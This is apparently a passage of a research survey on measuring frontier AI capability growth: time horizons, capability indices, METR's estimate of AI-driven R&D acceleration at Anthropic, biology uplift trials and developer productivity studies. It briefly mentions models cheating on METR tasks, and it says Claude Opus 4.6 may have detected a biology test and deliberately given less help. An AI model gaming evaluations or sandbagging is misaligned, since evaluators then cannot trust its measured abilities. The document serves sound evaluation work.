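The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains a similar measure for cyber tasks, which it discusses in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Tracking cyber tasks separately avoids one problem with METR's measure, because strong results in ordinary programming cannot hide a change in hacking ability.

AISI first estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months and later revised this to 4.7 months. Two newer models then exceeded even the faster trend. An eightfold increase would take two years at the original rate but 14 months at the revised one. A network operator who had scheduled two years of defensive work would have had ten months less than planned, even before the two newer models appeared.

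AISI limits the number of tokens a model can use on each task. Without this limit, the strongest models might solve almost everything in the suite, leaving too few failures to fit a curve and calculate the horizon. The horizon measured under the limit is useful for comparing models released at different times. To judge what a well-funded attacker could do now, an evaluator would also need results at much higher token limits, even if they gave only a lower bound on the horizon.

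### Warning or record

The METR series can be judged by how well it predicted when models would reach longer horizons. In early 2025, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour, and METR's published doubling time was seven months. At that rate, the four doublings needed to reach 16 hours would have taken until the middle of 2027. METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours in May 2026, about a year earlier. Someone who used the 2025 trend to plan safeguards would have anticipated the increase but prepared for it too late.

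The January 2026 estimates did better. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling times of 89 and 131 days put the 16-hour mark in April and June 2026. That forecast was reasonably accurate and gave a few months' notice, but only to people who trusted the recent models over the full trend since 2019, which put it in October. In a public forecast in mid-January, Cotra, who now works at METR, started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By early March she considered that much too conservative.

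The series was much less useful for detecting a sudden jump by one model. Claude Opus 4.6 followed Claude Opus 4.5 by two and a half months. Over that period, the slowest of the three trends predicted an increase from about five hours to 6.5, and the fastest to about nine. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours contained both predictions. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

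The lower end of that interval was 44% of the central estimate. For an interval with the same proportions to lie wholly above nine hours, the central estimate would have had to be about 21 hours, beyond the point where METR considers its measurements reliable. This rough calculation ignores the uncertainty in the trend itself, but it means that the suite could not have confirmed a departure from the fastest trend when many people believed they were seeing one. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was even more uncertain, ranging from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated cheating.

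The public chart also gives poor early warning about individual models, because METR publishes a model's horizon only after the model is public, and an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR does not publish one for every release. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. The same tests would give more notice if developers gave METR access well before release and enough long tasks remained unsolved to measure the model's progress.

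## Detecting a change of pace with a combined index

METR's time horizons became hard to measure because they come from a single suite of tasks, most of which the best models had solved. A capabilities index statistically combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, so the index's builders can add harder tests as the old ones saturate. Epoch AI maintains one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

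A line through the leading models' index scores over time shows the pace of progress. If it bends upward, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than people have planned for. AI itself could cause such a bend if models help developers build their successors faster. In November 2026, METR published a study that looked for such a speed-up at Anthropic, using the company's own version of the index.

### One scale for many benchmarks

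Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistics behind the ECI. Each model m has an ability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep when the items are all about equally hard, because scores then climb from near zero to near 100% over a small range of ability.

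Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so it does not assume that models improve over time. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, so they anchored the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published ECI uses the same approach but a different scale.

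Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 4, a hard one has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, and a developer releases one model a year.

| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 2% |
| Year 1 | 1.5 | 88% | 5% |
| Year 2 | 2.0 | 98% | 12% |
| Year 3 | 3.0 | 99.97% | 50% |

Ability rose by 0.5 in each of the first two years and by 1.0 in the third, so the pace doubled. On the easy benchmark alone, progress seems to stall, with yearly gains of 38, 10 and 2 points. The hard benchmark's gains of about 3, 7 and 38 points look like a much sharper acceleration than the doubling that occurred.

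By year 3, the easy benchmark is saturated and gives the evaluator very little information. If 1% of its answer key were wrong, the newest model could score no more than 99%, which on that test alone would imply an ability of 2.15 instead of 3. The combined fit largely avoids this mistake because a model with an ability of 2.15 would score about 15% on the hard benchmark, and this model scored 50%.

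The evaluator can put both tests on one scale only because the same models were run on both. Without that overlap, the data could not show how much harder one test was than the other. The difficulty of new benchmarks is also hard to estimate because few models do well on them at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it for the newest tests.

### What one number leaves out

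A rise in the index does not show which ability has changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

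This is a serious limitation for anyone watching for a particular danger. The benchmarks in the study lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model could become much better at planning laboratory work while its index score hardly moved. A change in the index can be a reason to rerun the biology and hacking tests, but the index can't replace them.

The score also depends on which benchmarks the builders include and how they count them. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles the weight of its content. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, and any faulty items or contamination in the tests also affect the index. Two organisations that combine different benchmarks can therefore measure different rates of progress for the same models.

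### Simulated and historical speed-ups

Ho and colleagues claim, based on synthetic data, that their method can reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months. They simulated models whose abilities rose linearly, then at a steeper linear rate from a set date, and generated benchmark scores for those models. Their detector fitted two joined lines to the leading models' estimated abilities, with the date of the bend estimated as part of the fit. It raised an alarm if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

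Detection took two to three months when the noise was moderate and every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up.

In simulations without any speed-up, the detector still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If one period in ten contained a real speed-up and the detector caught every one, fewer than one alarm in four would be genuine. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

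On real scores, the detector placed a bend in April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold speed-up was just short of the twofold level set for an alarm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise gives a 90% acceleration in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October of that year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares how well different curves predict data left out of the fit and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

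Epoch AI plausibly links the change to reasoning models, although the fitted bend came several months before those models became common. The method can't date a bend precisely with so few leading models. The findings are also retrospective, so they don't show that anyone would have recognised the speed-up by the summer of 2024.

### Anthropic's index and METR's estimate

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, for its public and internal models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of how it differs from Epoch's. His best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. If so, Anthropic's index is better for judging whether AI is speeding up AI research, but it would also rise faster for a developer that concentrates on coding.

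Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. The estimate in the later Haiku 5.5 card was about 1.7 times.

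METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work on a little-known site. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

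METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, the same data under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
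| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

A value of 1 would mean no change, and the 95% interval lies well above that. But as with other benchmark results, the interval doesn't account for choices made during the analysis, and one reasonable set of choices lowered the estimate to 1.1. There is fairly good evidence for some speed-up but much weaker evidence for a doubling.

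METR's estimate also came 13 months after October 2025, compared with two to three months in the simulations. Arranging and carrying out the study took some of that time. The real change may also have been gradual, and Anthropic has fewer models than the simulated industry.

### The effect of unreleased models

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR added newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October.

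These models changed the size of the estimate and also helped distinguish a faster pace from a single step up. thezvi writes that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that progress had taken one step up with Claude Mythos and then continued at the old rate. A step lifts every later model above the old trend by the same amount, whereas a faster pace widens the gap with each new model, so an evaluator needs several models from after the step to tell them apart. In October 2026, the most informative ones were inside Anthropic, so an outsider using the same method with only public scores would have had to wait for their release.

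Evaluators who combine public and internal models need to date them all the same way. Suppose a developer usually releases a model three months after training it. If the evaluator dates public models by release and internal ones by the end of training, a year of progress will seem to have taken nine months. That mistake alone would make progress look a third faster.

### Attributing the cause

A bend in the index does not show what caused it. METR was confident that it could rule out faster growth in training compute. It attributed most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research and development, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

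The 80% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic staff disagreed about it. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, but saw signs that this could soon change. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts somewhat in the finding's favour.

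In informal Slack polls in October, employees using the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because employees had put little effort into them, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. The estimate could still be consistent with a company-wide speedup of about two times. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, all of it would take about half as long.

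METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. A forecaster should therefore not assume that the pace will keep doubling or that it will soon fall back.

### Easily graded tasks and the baseline

The AECI consists of well-specified tasks that software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveat that the speed-up might not extend to messier tasks. This worry is reasonable, because METR's update later that month reported weakness on judgement-based work. Anthropic's models may also have become better fitted to the benchmarks. However, METR notes that AECI growth has at times understated the growth in real-world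 effects. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes the newest scores less precise.

The choice of baseline affects the result just as much, because a speed-up is a ratio. METR's overall judgement compares the pace of progress in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. That baseline period starts around the bend that Epoch AI found, so the industry had already sped up. Anthropic's measured progress before October 2025, though, may have been unusually slow. If its true pace then was 30% higher than the scores suggest, a speed-up of 1.9 falls to about 1.5.

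The estimate of 1.4 for all developers adds to this doubt. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the estimate of 1.9 is too high. An evaluator could check those scores by rerunning Anthropic's older models with current harnesses and prompts, as METR did with its own tasks when it changed frameworks.

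### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

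Readers can therefore see the index estimate and its interval, but they can't properly examine the reasoning behind the 80% or the finding of no bottlenecks. They also can't repeat the measurement, because the models haven't been released. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

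Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason deserves weight, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could bring forward the dangers the study was meant to warn about. But a second reviewer could still read the full report under confidentiality terms and publish a verdict on whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

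A second reviewer would also help with conflicts of interest. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free computing tokens and controls METR's future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

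### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

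METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger study, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who describes the study as her colleagues' work, went further, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it drew on a small staff survey.

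The index cannot show whether the true value is above 2, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2. If future intervals had the same proportions, the lower end would pass 2 only when the central estimate reached about 2.5, so a developer who waited for that much certainty would act late. Acting as soon as the upper end reached 2 would mean acting at a central estimate of about 1.4, with more false alarms.

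Part of the dispute may be about whether the factor of 2 counts only the speed-up caused by AI or the whole increase in pace. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, then AI alone raised the pace about 1.7 times, which is below 2. If the whole increase counts, METR's overall judgement puts Anthropic at about the threshold. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress inside Anthropic and on where the company stood against its policy.

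## Checking biology scores against laboratory trials

A capabilities index can show that models are improving faster, but finding out what people can do with them requires a trial with human participants. Researchers have compared biology test scores with the results of such a trial. By early 2025, the best models were outscoring virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. That summer, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with access to models of the same generation.

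### What the written tests measure

The main written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025. It measures how well test-takers can give practical help with difficult problems in virology experiments. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The experts who provided the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

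The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open model from the company Reflection, gives the scoring rule as

Accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

where N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements in question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The bracket counts as 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so five correct judgements out of six earn nothing. Random guessing gets about 6% of four-statement questions right and 0.1% of ten-statement ones.

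In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) put the expert baseline at about 22%. The highest score they list is about 52%, for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The all-or-nothing rule widens that gap. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, these scores would mean that the experts judged 78% of statements correctly and the model 90%.

The VCT can still separate models, since even 52% is well below the maximum, but comparing models with experts has become less useful. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of the virologists in 2025, on questions from their own specialities. SecureBio reports that a score of 33% beats the median expert on a related test of routine molecular biology, and all 13 open models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored at least 43%. While models did worse than experts,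 developers could use the scores to help rule out danger. High scores don't show that a model is dangerous, because a model that answers well may still be little help to a beginner in the lab.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

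Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and were told the goal of each task, but not how to reach it. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

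Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference either. In cell culture, which came closest, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant. That result is less reliable, because excluding people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment creates.

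The models looked more helpful when judged by intermediate progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to the pooled results from all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals share an upper limit by coincidence.) The same analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is suggestive evidence of a modest benefit.

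### What nine completions can rule out

With only nine completions in total, the trial could easily have missed a real improvement. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them.

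The result does exclude very large effects. The interval for the core tasks ends well below a fivefold uplift, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example of an effect that such trials should be large enough to detect. The absolute success rate was 4 completions out of 77, with a 95% Wilson interval of 2% to 13%.

Most forecasters had expected far more novices to succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% success without models and 27% with them. Virologists gave medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. The trial is strong evidence that fewer than a quarter of novices would succeed under these conditions, but it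 does not rule out that models double a low success rate.

The conditions were easier than those of a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain, but its participants had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help.

If an observer had treated o3's VCT result as a warning that novices could now do this work, the trial would make that warning look like a false alarm. The warning might still prove correct with a long lead time, but only later trials could show that. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of the group with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size would usually fail to distinguish even 11% from the 6.6% in the internet group.

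### Uplift on paper

Novices gain much more from models on written tasks than in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which the laboratory participants could also use.

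Part of that ratio may come from the scoring. If a novice judges 60% of statements correctly alone and 75% with a model, the score on six-statement questions rises from 4.7% to 17.8%, or 3.8 times. Also, only ten people took the multiple-choice and short-answer tests.

Developers have run their own trials with experts. In Anthropic's trials, biologists wrote protocols for reconstructing a virus with or without a model, and graders scored the protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just under the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected the test and given less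 help than it could. In the trial of Claude Mythos Preview, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

These ratios also vary widely across other written trials. In Vaccaro and colleagues' table of published studies, the trial that Anthropic reported with Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an uplift of 2.1 on plans for acquiring a biological weapon. A later trial of the same model found an uplift of 1.5, which was not statistically significant. The ratio was 1.15 in OpenAI's early study with GPT-4 and 0.94 in a RAND study of 15 teams.

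Good instructions don't guarantee a better plan, either. In the Amazon study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with minimal training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some worked with a model from the start, some worked without one, and some wrote a plan alone and revised it with the model the next day. Graders sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's. But the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks.

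### Why novices gained less in the laboratory

Low statistical power can't easily explain all of the difference between the written and laboratory results. The interval for the written tests starts at 2.63, and both laboratory intervals end at 2.62. The comparison is rough because the ratios describe different outcomes with different baselines, but it suggests that something besides chance reduced the benefit.

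Written tests don't measure hands-on skill, and both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Demonstrations may teach manual techniques better than text does, but the results for individual tasks only partly fit this explanation. Researchers had expected cell culture to depend heavily on skills people learn from a mentor, yet novices did much better at it than expected, and models seemed to help more with it than with any other task.

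Models were particularly disappointing in molecular cloning, where participants needed them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials. The models often got both wrong. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. This suggests the models were too weak for the task, and newer ones may do better. VCT scores have since risen from about 41% for GPT-5, which participants had only for the last two weeks of the trial, to about 52% for GPT-5.5.

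Many participants also made poor use of the models. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model to diagnose a problem. In the written study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were evidently not getting all the help the models could give. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how heavily people used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture. This is weak evidence about whether heavier use helped, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

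The evidence therefore supports several causes, in proportions that differ by task. Another trial could separate them by adding one group with previous laboratory experience and another that has a skilled user put its questions to the model. If the experienced group gained much more than the novices, the obstacle would probably be a lack of practical knowledge. A large gain from skilled prompting would suggest elicitation instead. Repeating the trial with older and newer models would show how much of the problem came from the models.

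### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Such trials are too slow to run for every model. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors writes that the trial took four people more than a year, and that developers released four new frontier models while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the VCT. The co-author proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use in between.

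Vaccaro and colleagues propose turning past trials into a statistical surrogate, a formula that estimates uplift from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the success rate or score of people with the model divided by that of people without it. Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight that researchers fit to the results of earlier trials. For biology, the benchmarks might be a graduate-level exam and a test of how reliably the model follows instructions. Developers would calculate U for each new model and run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set level.

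The published results show how a surrogate with little data can mislead. Anterola and colleagues list both kinds of result for three models.

| Model | VCT score | Uplift in Anthropic's expert trial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 35% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 38% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 42% | slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 |

A straight line through the first two models predicts an uplift of about 2.2 for the third, above Anthropic's level of 2, but the trial found a small decline.

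Vaccaro and colleagues don't say how many trials a surrogate needs, but the novice trial allows a rough estimate. Suppose uplift truly doubles as the score on one benchmark rises from 35% to 55%, and researchers spread their trials evenly over that range. For an 80% chance of detecting the trend at the 5% significance level, the number of trials is about

m ≈ 12 × (2.8s / ln 2)²

where s is the standard error of the logarithm of the uplift ratio in each trial. The novice trial's confidence interval implies that s is about 0.61, so researchers would need a little over 70 trials of that precision. At two a year, that would take more than 35 years. Larger trials would reduce the number, but the total would still be around 11,000 participants. With the precision of the written study, about a dozen trials would be enough, but the surrogate would then predict performance on paper. Scoring intermediate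 steps in the laboratory is a better way to save participants, since many more people reach them than finish.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if a single benchmark determines uplift and every trial uses comparable people and tasks. Adding benchmarks would require more trials, especially since scores on different tests tend to rise together, making it hard to tell which test matters. Measuring uplift as a ratio also causes problems. If half the people without a model succeed, uplift can't exceed 2, and if none of them do, it is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite case as a sign of a new capability, but in a small trial the control group could simply have been unlucky.

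Even with more data, a surrogate could become inaccurate if people start using models differently. The 2025 participants asked for advice and then did the work themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can increasingly carry out some biological design work on their own. Such an agent might score about the same on the VCT as an older model that only gave advice, yet help a novice far more. A surrogate fitted to trials of advice-giving models would underestimate the agent's uplift, and the low prediction would not trigger the human trial that could have revealed the error.

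Whatever the surrogate predicts, spot checks therefore need to follow a schedule, with extra checks when developers introduce a new kind of tool. In some cases, they also need to happen before a model is released. The METR post proposes twice-yearly trials only for releases that a developer can largely reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as Reflection did with Beam, it can't recall the copies if a later trial finds a large uplift.

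## Checking software and cyber scores against real work and incidents

Software scores are easier to check against real use than biology scores, because developers already work with the models every day. Since 2026 there have also been real break-ins to compare with hacking scores.

### Trials with working developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, breaking up large projects into pieces that would take an hour or two. METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), although the developers thought AI was making them faster.

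The leading model at the time had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, close to the length of these tasks. But a horizon measures what an agent can finish alone, and doesn't count the time a person spends instructing it and checking its work. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of a developer's one-hour tasks, and the developer redoes the other half from scratch. The agent saves time only if instructing it and checking its work takes less than 30 minutes per task.

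In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

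A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold the tasks that AI helps with most. If AI saves 70% of the time on three of ten equally long tasks and 5% on the other seven, it saves about 25% overall, but a trial that includes only the other seven would find 5%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

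Surveys cost much less than trials, and METR (2026) treats them as a useful complement to other evidence. It considers them flawed mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The developers in the first trial, for example, got even the direction of the effect wrong.

### Code that passes its tests

METR also ran an AI agent on a small set of tasks from the first trial and reported in 2025 that its code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. Kirgis and colleagues cite a later study finding that project maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic tests. These tests usually don't check whether code is readable, follows the project's style and will be easy to maintain.

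Such rejections can greatly shorten a time horizon. If maintainers reject half of the passing solutions at every task length, a model that passes the tests on 80% of tasks gets only 40% of its work accepted. It would have to pass the tests every time to reach 50%, so its 50% time horizon would be close to zero by the maintainers' standard. The benchmark could still show the right rate of growth if the rejected share stays constant as models improve.

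Open-ended research is even less like a benchmark task. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents on the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, giving them thousands of dollars of computing credit and six days. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two cases are too few to give a success rate. But the agents' judgement seems weak from the logs, which fits METR's finding that models do worse where software can't check the answer.

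### Records from inside the companies

Developers can also measure how often agents succeed at real tasks that staff give them. In September 2026, OpenAI explained its method, in which an AI classifier looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded and estimates how long the task would have taken a person. In November, OpenAI published these success rates for agents working on their own, excluding tasks with an uncertain outcome.

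| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using this and similar data from Google, that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that agents' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He estimates that benchmarks imply horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

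Those multiples correspond to benchmark horizons of about six and nine hours, which METR has not measured. Naam estimated these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the index. The longest 80% horizon he shows from METR's own tests is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure instead, the gaps are about 27-fold and 15-fold.

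The human times may also differ, since the people METR timed for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had no background on the task. An expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster, according to the estimate Naam cites. A tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to between 1.5-fold and fourfold, but it applies only if the companies' figures are for such experts. OpenAI describes its figures only as the estimated time a human would take.

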